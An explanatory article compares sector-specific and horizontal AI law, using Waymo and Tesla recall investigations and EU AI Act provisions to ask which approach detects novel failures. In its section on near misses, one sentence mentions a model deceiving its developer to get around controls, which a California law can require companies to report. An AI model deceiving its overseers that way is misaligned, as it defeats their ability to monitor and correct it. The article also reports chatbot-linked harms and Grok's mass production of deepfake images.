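# Sector-specific and horizontal AI law: which approach catches novel failures?

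## What are sector-specific and horizontal AI laws, and what counts as catching a novel failure?

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the regulators of particular industries and through laws that apply to AI, personal data or consumers in any industry. In the United States, the federal road safety agency oversees robotaxis, the medical products agency oversees programs that read medical scans, and the consumer finance agency oversees credit scores. The European Union's 2024 AI Act instead sets a single scheme for all industries, with duties that depend on how risky a use of AI is.

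Sector-specific and horizontal AI laws both have to deal with failures that nobody planned for. In September 2025, for example, driverless cars run by the American company Waymo began driving past stopped school buses after a software update. Comparing how well the two kinds of law catch such failures requires definitions, because the two kinds overlap and "catching" can mean several things.

### Two approaches, usually mixed

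Sector-specific (or sectoral) law consists of rules and a regulator for one industry. It covers AI because AI is part of that industry's products or services. For example, driving software is vehicle equipment, and a scoring model is a step in a lending decision. Many of these rules are older than the technology. Horizontal (or cross-sector) law applies across industries. Some horizontal laws, such as the AI Act, are specifically about AI. Others, such as data protection and consumer protection law, cover AI because it processes personal data or because companies sell it to the public.

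The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made a similar distinction between "horizontal" and "vertical" regulation while the EU was negotiating the Act. Its vertical category is slightly wider than sector law because it includes rules for one type of AI. For example, China's regulation of recommendation algorithms covers the spread of information, price-setting and the dispatch of workers, which span more than one industry.

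The European Commission describes four levels of risk in the AI Act. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses face the strictest requirements, including risk assessment, activity logs and human oversight, but these apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, and the Act adds no rules for the rest, such as spam filters. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, while in the US no specialist regulator covers both. Lölfing (2026), a lawyer who compares the two systems, describes the American one as a fragmented mix of state laws, sector-specific enforcement and voluntary standards.

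Real legal systems don't fit neatly under either label, as the three products from the opening example show. *Annex I* of the Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, divides EU product laws into two groups. Medical devices are in Section A, so a diagnostic program that needs outside certification will generally have to meet the Act's high-risk duties as well as device law. Motor vehicles are in Section B. According to the EU's 2026 regulation amending the Act, high-risk AI in Section B products is "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act, and the sector's own laws will later adopt matching requirements. A robotaxi in Munich would therefore answer mainly to vehicle regulators, much as it does in Phoenix.

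Enforcement is mixed as well, since the AI Act is a horizontal law enforced largely by sector regulators. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the authority that already regulates medical devices also enforces the Act for them, and a bank's financial supervisor enforces it for the bank's high-risk credit models. Member states may choose a different authority if they ensure coordination. If a banking supervisor used the Act to uncover a faulty credit model, the legal duty would come from horizontal law and the expertise from a sector regulator, so any judgment about which approach worked would have to separate the two.

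Other countries mix the approaches differently. Britain has five cross-sector principles that are applied according to each sector's context, as a comparison by the law firm Steptoe explains. China has separate rules for different AI applications, but they share one registry where developers must file their algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that neither approach is fully sufficient on its own, because a purely horizontal law cannot set meaningful requirements for every application, and many separate vertical rules are hard to comply with. These arguments are about clarity and cost, so they don't settle which approach catches failures.

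### The regulators

Eight bodies or groups of bodies recur in the documented cases:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, meaning formal corrections or removals of a defective product, which for software may be an update.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and incidents, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which it has no power to enforce.
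- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including many diagnostic programs, and collects reports of injuries and malfunctions.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces US federal law on consumer finance, including rules on credit reports and lending.
- State regulators in the US issue permits for driverless cars, supervise lenders and insurers, and enforce state consumer law.
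- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices in most US industries, which makes it the closest American equivalent to a horizontal regulator of AI.
- Data protection authorities in each EU member state enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, in every industry.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, and also AI systems whose maker belongs to the same company or group as the maker of the underlying model, with exceptions where a sector supervisor is in charge.

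### Three kinds of failure

Almost any AI failure looks foreseeable if described loosely enough. The legal scholar Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), lists well-known dangers: software can crash, a system that works well in one situation may fail badly in another, and complex combinations of people and machines are prone to cascades of failure. Almost no failure would count as novel under descriptions this broad, so a more useful criterion is whether any existing rule, test or reporting form had described the particular behaviour before it appeared. This criterion separates three kinds of failure.

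Some failures repeat known hazards. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, and it may find that the software did nothing wrong. Either way, drivers have hit children like this for as long as there have been cars, so recognising the danger required no new concept.

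Other failures involve known hazards, such as floods and roadworks, in a new form. A notice from NHTSA (2026) describes Waymo's 2026 recall of driving software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Another notice from NHTSA (2026) covers a June recall of up to 3,871 units whose software might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. A human driver who slows for water has usually seen it, so a test designed around inattentive drivers might well miss software that slows and then drives in.

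The last kind, the truly novel failure, is harmful or unlawful behaviour that no rule, test or form had described. Clear examples are rare. A good candidate occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car met a school bus loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car correctly stopped, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash.

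The outcome in the Austin case was a known hazard, since passing a stopped school bus is an ordinary traffic offence in Texas. The mechanism was less familiar, because the software stopped correctly and a remote worker several states away then gave it the wrong answer. The mechanism is the better guide for judging detection because it determines what an inspector would have had to look for. A form with a box for "passed a school bus" would have recorded the event but not the remote worker's role in it.

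Horizontal laws tend to use general words, such as "accuracy" or "fairness", and a lawyer can nearly always argue that such a word already covered a failure. If we accepted that argument, no failure would be novel under horizontal law, so horizontal law could never catch a novel one. To avoid this bias, it is fairer to require the same precision of both approaches when deciding whether a law already covered a failure. For example, a duty to be accurate does not describe a car that stops for a bus, asks for help and leaves on bad advice, so that failure can still count as novel under a law that imposes only such a duty.

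### Five measures of a catch

Five measures let us compare cases as different as a robotaxi and a refused loan. Waymo's trouble with school buses began before the Austin incident, and those earlier events show how each measure works. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

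The detection channel is how a regulator first learned of a failure, such as through a mandatory report, a complaint, an inspection, a news story or outside research. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the news. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the agency's investigation, has the entry "Prompted By: Media Reports". Waymo itself told the agency about the Santa Monica collision on the same day.

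A reporting trigger is an event that creates a legal duty to report, such as a crash, an injury or a data breach. A standing federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and the collision with the child qualified. The Atlanta car hit nothing, so there was no crash to trigger a report, however close the car came to the children.

Detection lag is the time from the first known occurrence of a failure to the regulator's first formal action on it. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation on 17 October 2025, 25 days after the Atlanta incident. In Santa Monica the lag was five days. The first known occurrence may not be the first, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before Atlanta. The agency had also been in contact with Waymo before it opened the investigation, so using the formal date can make a regulator look slower than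 it was. A failure that never comes to light has no measurable lag, so an average over known cases will make a regulator that misses many failures look better than it is.

Noticing an event is different from diagnosing its cause. In the school-bus case, Waymo diagnosed the cause and explained it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA that December. Its software had long included features to stop a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus and moved it to clear the road. Waymo's engineers worked this out in October while studying a rise in such events, although NHTSA's investigation opened the same month and may have added some urgency.

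The last measure is whether anyone checked how the product behaved after the fix, not just whether the company had installed it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. NHTSA did check, but only on 6 November 2026, almost a year later, when it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It did so because most of the incidents its investigation had identified happened after the update. The Austin incident also happened after the update, but in that case the car had stopped and waited for an answer, so the later incidents may well have more than one cause.

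### Why a response is not a detection

NHTSA responded to the school-bus failure but did not detect it. Its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), traces the whole investigation to a media report of one incident. Still, the agency's response was fairly quick and preceded a recall.

The distinction matters because a regulator can be good at one task and poor at the other. An agency that relies on the news will learn about failures that the public can see and editors find interesting, such as a car driving around a school bus in front of children. It will miss a credit model that turns down several thousand people for a bad reason, because each applicant sees only a single refusal. A credit regulator will therefore miss far more failures than a car regulator, even if both respond equally well to press reports.

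One test of detection is whether the regulator would have learned of the failure if no outsider had published it. For Atlanta, this is uncertain. Waymo's own field monitoring picked up a school-bus incident on the same date, 22 September. The company later identified that incident as the first known case of the defect, and its engineers had a fix ready by the end of October. Waymo might have filed a recall without any press coverage. But a manufacturer is required to file one only once it has determined that a safety defect exists, and Waymo did not decide on a recall until 2 December, more than six weeks after the agency opened its investigation.

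News stories count as a detection channel because an agency's staff can learn of failures by reading them, which is inexpensive. But the agency has no control over this channel, since no rule requires reporters to look into the next failure or to do so in time.

Complaints are harder to classify because a customer notices the harm, but the law created the office that receives the complaint. The regulator deserves credit for detection when its staff recognise a pattern across complaints that no single customer could have seen. If the regulator acts on one complaint that already explains the failure, it is responding to the failure rather than detecting it.

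## Why might either approach notice unexpected failures sooner?

To find an unexpected failure in complaints or crash reports, a regulator needs enough related reports to form a pattern and enough knowledge of the industry to tell that the pattern is abnormal. People who favour sector regulators mostly argue that these regulators know their industries better, while those who favour horizontal law mostly argue that a law that applies everywhere leaves fewer failures outside it and could send every report to one office. A simple calculation suggests that the better approach depends on how widely a failure spreads across industries.

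### The case for sector regulators

Coglianese (2023) argues in *Regulating Machine Learning* that AI is too varied for any single agency to oversee. Judging a share-trading algorithm takes knowledge of financial markets, judging a diagnostic program takes knowledge of medicine, and agencies with this knowledge already exist. Coglianese therefore rejects US Congressman Ted Lieu's proposal for "a dedicated agency to regulate A.I.", but accepts that regulators also need to understand the software and urges them to build up their own data science. An agency that understands brakes but not software might blame a driver for something the software did. As a reason for horizontal rules, the Carnegie Endowment notes that overtaxed sector regulators may lack the capacity to consider AI at all.

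Knowing an industry helps a regulator detect unexpected failures partly because the regulator knows how much failure is normal. Banks lose some money to fraud every year, so they watch for losses above an expected range instead of treating each loss as a crisis. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) recommend the same method for AI harms that never stop completely, with an alarm when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. They add that the method works only once firms have agreed on categories of failure and report them consistently. Industries with long-established reporting forms are closer to meeting these conditions, although a form built around known failures may have no category for a new one.

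A horizontal regulator could collect the same figures and still not know which are alarming. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a general technical standard can require a company to measure its errors but can't set a limit that makes sense in every industry. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for how to measure errors and sector standards for the limits.

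Sector regulators also have existing powers over the companies they oversee, and regular contact with them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI outside the United States and China. It found five documents for financial firms, none of which created a statutory duty, but classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable in practice because a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect to be questioned at their next meeting. The paper concludes that regulating by sector is faster and easier to enforce but covers less. Speed matters most for detection, because a supervisor who already examines a bank's lending can ask about a strange credit model without waiting for a new law.

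Gikay (2024) makes a broader case for "incremental regulation" in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*. Under this approach, each sector's regulator adjusts existing rules as evidence of harm builds up, and no comprehensive AI law is necessary. Besides using specialist knowledge, the approach avoids a single point of failure. If a country's only AI regulator came under industry influence or chose a misguided enforcement policy, every sector would suffer. Several agencies are likely to try different strategies, and some may do better than others. That variety seems especially valuable for novel failures, because nobody knows in advance where to look for them.

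Gikay also doubts that a comprehensive law can keep up with new risks. The European Commission can add uses to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, but only under the list's eight existing headings. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A sector regulator with general powers over its industry may be able to act in that time.

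Gikay acknowledges some weaknesses of sector regulators, including tunnel vision, agendas that follow passing public attention, and inconsistent treatment of similar risks. Incremental regulation can also be slow to catch failures because it waits for evidence of harm. Gikay's own example is the British police's use of live facial recognition. An independent review of six deployments in London between 2016 and 2019 put the technology's success rate at only 19%. Yet by Gikay's account, British police had not wrongly arrested anyone through a misidentification by the end of 2023, because officers check the alerts before acting. Gikay concludes that a ban based on the error rate alone would have been a mistake. That may be right, but the error rate was also an early warning of a problem that a count of wrongful arrests would reveal only after police had arrested the wrong person.

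Sector regulators may also have reasons not to look very hard for failures. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that duties to promote innovation or competitiveness can undermine a regulator's work on safety. It also found that post-market monitoring, which tracks how a product behaves once it is in use, has not worked particularly well in some sectors, though more resources can help. British AI policy has since moved towards promotion. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the government in 2023 expected sector regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, but the next government's action plan encourages them to promote AI innovation.

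### The case for horizontal law

Sector regulators can't notice failures in sectors that have no regulator. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that "large swathes" of the British economy have little or no sector regulation. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, for example, and an uneven network of bodies covers education and policing. If a program that sorts job applications began rejecting people for a bizarre reason, it would be unclear whose job it was to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* recommends exploring an AI ombudsman, who would help people with complaints and show regulators what harms are occurring. Gaps are common elsewhere too. Schwab and colleagues found no sector-specific rules on general-purpose AI in half of the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

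A horizontal law closes these gaps in theory, but it can create others. Bisconti and Galisai warn that when a digital regulator and a sector regulator share responsibility for a product, each may assume the other is checking it.

Another argument for horizontal law is that its duties need not depend on one industry's idea of harm. Schwab and colleagues note that when a country uses an existing reporting system for AI, that system's triggers determine which AI failures must be reported. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. The AI Act has a broader definition of the "serious incidents" that companies must report. It includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover discrimination in hiring as well as in lending.

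This broad definition is hard to apply. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a company would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data. Engineers who can't tell when a duty applies may well report very little. Sector regulators can also update what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, has told financial firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes. This adds a new trigger to an existing reporting system and lets officials pick out the AI cases.

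The argument for horizontal law most relevant to novel failures is that one office could see a pattern across many minor reports. Gomez and colleagues tested this idea on ten incidents, using criteria they had designed to decide which incidents need an international response. Five qualified, two of them only because the criteria grouped small cases that shared a root cause. Those two were a wave of non-consensual deepfake images and psychological harm from chatbots. At its peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 of the deepfake images an hour, and no single image would have justified an international response. Because the researchers chose the incidents and tested their own criteria, the exercise shows that grouping can matter but not how often it does.

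However, horizontal law doesn't guarantee that anyone will group the reports. Under the AI Act, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), incident reports go to different parts of the EU system, and no body has a mandate to consolidate them. In their twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different AI providers. One of the best examples of grouping comes from a sector law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes financial firms combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. Horizontal law therefore makes it easier to pool reports across industries, but so far it has not led to such pooling.

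Cost is the usual objection to a central regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) estimated that a central AI regulator with new legal requirements would cost about £7.6 billion over ten years, while leaving AI to existing regulators, with some central support, would cost about £390 million. The British government preferred the second option. But nearly all the extra cost came from the new requirements on businesses, so an office that only collected and compared reports would be far cheaper. The department also expected the central regulator to bring consumers the greatest benefits, including less harm from AI, but didn't put a monetary value on the reduction in harm. Its figures are a reason to worry about the cost of a central regulator, but they don't show that existing regulators would find failures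 sooner.

### When pooling reports helps: a worked example

The following calculation is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a flaw in a widely used AI model produces an average of 6 reports a year, spread evenly across three industries, and that a regulator acts once it has received 4 reports in a year. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of receiving at least k reports, when the average is λ, is then:

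P(N ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If all the reports reach one desk, λ is 6 and k is 4. The terms in the square brackets, 1 + 6 + 18 + 36, sum to 61, and e^(−6) is about 0.00248. Multiplying these gives 0.151, the chance that the desk receives too few reports to act. The chance that it acts within the year is therefore about 85%.

If three regulators each receive a third of the reports, λ is 2 for each of them. The terms in the brackets then add up to 6.33, and e^(−2) is about 0.135, so each regulator has a 0.857 chance of receiving too few reports. The chance that all three receive too few is 0.857³, or 0.63, so there is about a 37% chance that any of them acts. Pooling is also faster if regulators keep a running count instead of starting again each year. The pooled desk receives its fourth report after eight months on average, while the first of the three separate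 regulators to reach four takes about fifteen months.

Real regulators also receive reports that look similar but have other causes. Suppose each industry produces an average of one such report a year. The pooled desk then receives an average of three, and if it still acted on 4 reports, it would open a needless investigation in about 35% of years. Raising its threshold to 7 reduces this to about 3%. The separate regulators can keep their threshold of 4, because each receives an average of only one unrelated report a year. The chance that at least one of the three raises a false alarm in a given year is about 6%.

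If the flaw is present, the pooled desk expects 6 + 3 = 9 reports and needs 7 to act, so it has about a 79% chance of acting. Each separate regulator expects 2 + 1 = 3 reports and needs 4, so its chance of receiving too few is 0.647. The chance that at least one of the three acts is 1 − 0.647³, or about 73%.

Now suppose the flaw affects only one industry. That industry's regulator expects all 6 reports about the flaw plus 1 unrelated report, and it still needs only 4, so its chance of acting rises to about 92%. The pooled desk still expects 9 reports and needs 7, so its chance of acting stays the same.

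| Situation | One pooled desk | Separate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw spread over three industries, no unrelated reports | 85% | 37% |
| No flaw, unrelated reports only (false alarm) | 3% | 6% |
| Flaw spread over three industries, plus unrelated reports | 79% | 73% |
| Flaw in one industry, plus unrelated reports | 79% | 92% |

The model predicts that pooling reports makes it easier to notice failures spread thinly across industries, and that specialisation makes it easier to notice failures concentrated in one. An AI system that sometimes misreads dates might cause a few errors each in hospitals, banks and insurers, too few in any one industry to attract attention. Waymo's trouble with school buses could appear only in reports about roads, and adding reports from hospitals would have made it harder to see.

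The narrow gap between the pooled desk's 79% and the separate regulators' 73% can mislead. The regulators' chance of acting rose from 37% to 73% when the unrelated reports arrived, but only because those reports also count towards the four needed to act. The regulators got no better at seeing the flaw, and some of their investigations would begin with a mixed set of cases. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pooled desk, which has the lower rate of false alarms. Lowering its threshold to 6 would raise its false alarms to about 8%, but it would catch the flaw about 88% of the time. It would then do much better than the separate regulators when the flaw is widespread, but still worse than the specialist when the flaw affects only one industry.

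A more important assumption is that staff at the pooled desk can tell which reports belong together. A misread scan and a refused loan may look unrelated even if the same model caused both. In the first version of the example, if staff recognised only half of the relevant reports, the desk would in effect receive 3 a year, and its chance of acting would fall from 85% to about 35%. This is slightly worse than the three separate regulators, so pooling would no longer help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends giving incident reports to agencies with expertise in the relevant field. This might reduce the problem, because specialists could interpret the reports a central office has collected.

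### Failures that trigger no report

The calculation assumes six reports a year, but many failures produce none. If nothing obliges or prompts anyone to report a failure, the expected number of reports, λ, is zero and neither arrangement will catch the failure by counting. Partial reporting also lowers the chance of detection. If only 2 of the 6 reports were filed, a pooled desk would have about a 14% chance of acting, compared with 37% for three separate regulators who received all six between them. Reporting requirements may therefore matter more than whether the reports go to one regulator or several.

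Near misses are the clearest omission. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), most official definitions of an AI incident, including those of the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, cover only harm that has already happened. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. A California law for developers of the most advanced models is a rare exception to the focus on harm. Gomez and colleagues explain that it can require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody was harmed.

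Other harms have no single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A law that requires reports of separate incidents has no obvious place for such a figure. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring harms like this against an agreed baseline, but companies would first have to measure them in the same way.

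Regulators can also look for failures without waiting for a report. Bisconti and Galisai note that near misses in AI systems often come to light only when someone studies the logs, which are records of what the system did. Horizontal law can require every high-risk system to keep logs, including those in industries with no regulator of their own. But recognizing which entries are strange may take someone who knows the industry.

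## What did road-safety regulators catch in automated vehicles?

NHTSA publishes a short document when it opens an investigation and a report on every recall, so anyone can trace how it learned of a failure and how long it took to act. In the cases below, the agency learned of crashes mostly from the companies involved, and of dangerous driving that hurt nobody mostly from journalists, car owners and school officials. A company's own engineers had sometimes noticed the dangerous driving first.

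### How NHTSA looks for defects

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects once those vehicles are on the road. Its main source of information on automated driving is Standing General Order 2021-01, which it issued in June 2021 and renewed in 2026. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. It doesn't cover general-purpose assistants in the dashboard.

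Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deploys. Operators of driverless cars must also report lesser collisions, in monthly batches. In June 2025, an amendment extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day after the company learns of it to five. It also ended the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, and it excused driverless operators from reporting collisions that caused very little damage.

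All of these triggers require a collision, so a car that runs a red light without hitting anything does not trigger a report. Owner complaints partly fill this gap, because anyone can send NHTSA a complaint about a vehicle whether or not it has crashed. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation reads the complaints alongside crash reports and the news.

If NHTSA staff suspect a defect, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for data. If they are still concerned after reviewing the data, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which can involve vehicle tests, detailed crash reconstruction and comparisons with competing products. Many investigations end when the manufacturer agrees to a recall. Manufacturers have often installed software fixes before filing the recall papers. If NHTSA later doubts that a fix worked, it can open a recall query.

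### School buses: dangerous driving with no crash

Waymo's school-bus failure arose from an interaction between two software features. One is a long-standing feature that moves a car out of a bus's way. The other, which Waymo changed in August 2025, predicts other road users' behaviour. Engineers who tested each feature separately could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo deployed the changed software widely in mid-September, according to the recall report on NHTSA's website. The first known incident was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo has linked the defect to 12 incidents that led to citations, the first of which happened on 25 September.

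None of this reached NHTSA through an official channel. Waymo's cars had not hit anything, so the Standing General Order did not require a report. The EU's AI Act probably would not have required one either, since it leaves most vehicle matters to vehicle law. When NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 17 October, it listed no owner complaints, no manufacturer reports and one news story about a car in Atlanta. The agency was right to act on that story. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the Atlanta car's mistake was unlikely to be the only one of its kind.

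The best evidence came from the Austin Independent School District, which by late November had documented 19 incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses and had asked the company to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so, whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, after reviewing how often human drivers also illegally pass school buses. Waymo announced the decision on 5 December but refused to suspend service near schools (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

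The timing suggests that NHTSA's question helped prompt the recall, although Waymo may already have been moving toward one. The recall required Waymo to explain the defect publicly and describe a remedy that NHTSA could later check. It didn't change the cars, because Waymo had finished updating all 3,067 a week before the email.

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the district passed them to the police, according to Education Week (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. Bus cameras capture any vehicle that passes a stopped bus, whoever or whatever is driving, so they can catch a failure whose mechanism nobody has thought of, as long as somebody already records the outcome. They also gave the authorities a count that didn't depend on Waymo. The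 company's 12 citations and Austin's 19 incidents measure slightly different things, but a regulator with only the company's number would have had a less complete picture.

### The incidents after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses in Austin after the recall, and the school district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026. The NTSB can only make recommendations. It looks for human and organisational causes as well as technical ones, and it made both Waymo and the district parties to the investigation.

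The NTSB's broader remit was useful. Seven weeks after an incident on 12 January, the agency published the account of how a remote worker's wrong answer sent a stopped car past a school bus. The car had been the first vehicle to stop, and four others had driven past the bus before the worker answered. The NTSB also named another incident, two days after the first, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but gave no cause.

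Waymo's recall was unlikely to have prevented the mistake of 12 January, because the company's description of the remedy mentions no change to how remote workers answer questions. The remedy stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still, and made other, unspecified improvements around school buses. An inspector who checked only whether every car had the new software would have found full compliance and missed the problem.

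NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026, almost ten months after that incident. It had kept its original investigation open in the meantime, so it did not ignore the matter for that whole time. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA has said only that there were "a large number" of these incidents. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

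NHTSA said that a majority of the incidents came after the fix, but the period after the fix was also much longer. The first known incident came only eight weeks before the end of the update, while the query opened 50 weeks after it. At a constant rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would be consistent with a large fall in the rate, especially as Waymo's fleet was growing. Even then, the fix would not have solved the problem.

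### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo similarly recalled its software over freeway problems in June 2026 and again in November. The problems behind the June recall began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

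Waymo's explanation resembled the one for the school buses. Its software had sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and had also given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In both cases, a feature that made sense in ordinary traffic overrode a more important reason to stop or stay out. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all of its driverless cars by 29 June.

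The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three cars entered a lane that workers had closed with cones. The next day, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, a car tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

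California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and filed a recall with NHTSA on 19 November, although it had not yet found a permanent remedy. Nobody had reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane incidents.

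The DMV could move quickly because it controlled a permit. It had to show that the cars kept entering construction zones, but it didn't have to find the cause or prove a defect. The ban came within days of the November incidents. Seven cars had done much the same thing in the Bay Area about six months before the ban. State officials responded well to the pattern of incidents, but only after letting Waymo try its own remedies.

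Waymo filed another recall on the same day, about officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. This failure is arguably more novel than the one involving closed lanes, and it was discovered through a crash. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

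Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for the two November recalls and notes that each seems to cover Waymo's entire fleet, so adding their counts together would count the same cars twice. That fleet includes cars with the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the school-bus recall (3,067 cars) and the June freeway recall (3,871) covered only cars with the fifth, at different dates. The recall query covers 172 fewer cars than the school-bus recall did, possibly because Waymo has retired some.

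### Failures that crash reports and complaints revealed

Crash reporting has worked better for failures that end in a collision. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA opened an investigation the same day the company filed its formal report.

Tesla's crashes are a more informative example because they revealed a weakness in the technology. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras and requires constant supervision. Glare, dust or fog can degrade the camera images, so Tesla built a system to detect this and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million vehicles after four crash reports suggested that the warning system didn't work properly.

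NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla reported further crashes in its answers to the agency's questions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. No driver had complained about the problem, so without the reporting duty NHTSA would probably have had to identify it from police records and news stories.

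The duty to report may also have prompted Tesla to act. The company reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning system the next day, almost four months before NHTSA opened its investigation. Having to describe a fatal crash to a regulator may make engineers focus on the problem. But the same internal review might have led to both the report and the update, in which case the duty to report mattered less.

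Tesla's own analysis suggested that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, nearly 21 months after Tesla began work on it, NHTSA still didn't know when the company had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis that month.

NHTSA opened another investigation of FSD in October 2025 because cars were running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), 44 of the 58 incidents came from complaints, and only three of those 44 involved a crash. The other 14 came from crash reports and the news, and 11 of them involved a crash. If NHTSA had relied on the Standing General Order alone, it would have seen the collisions but missed most of the incidents without a crash.

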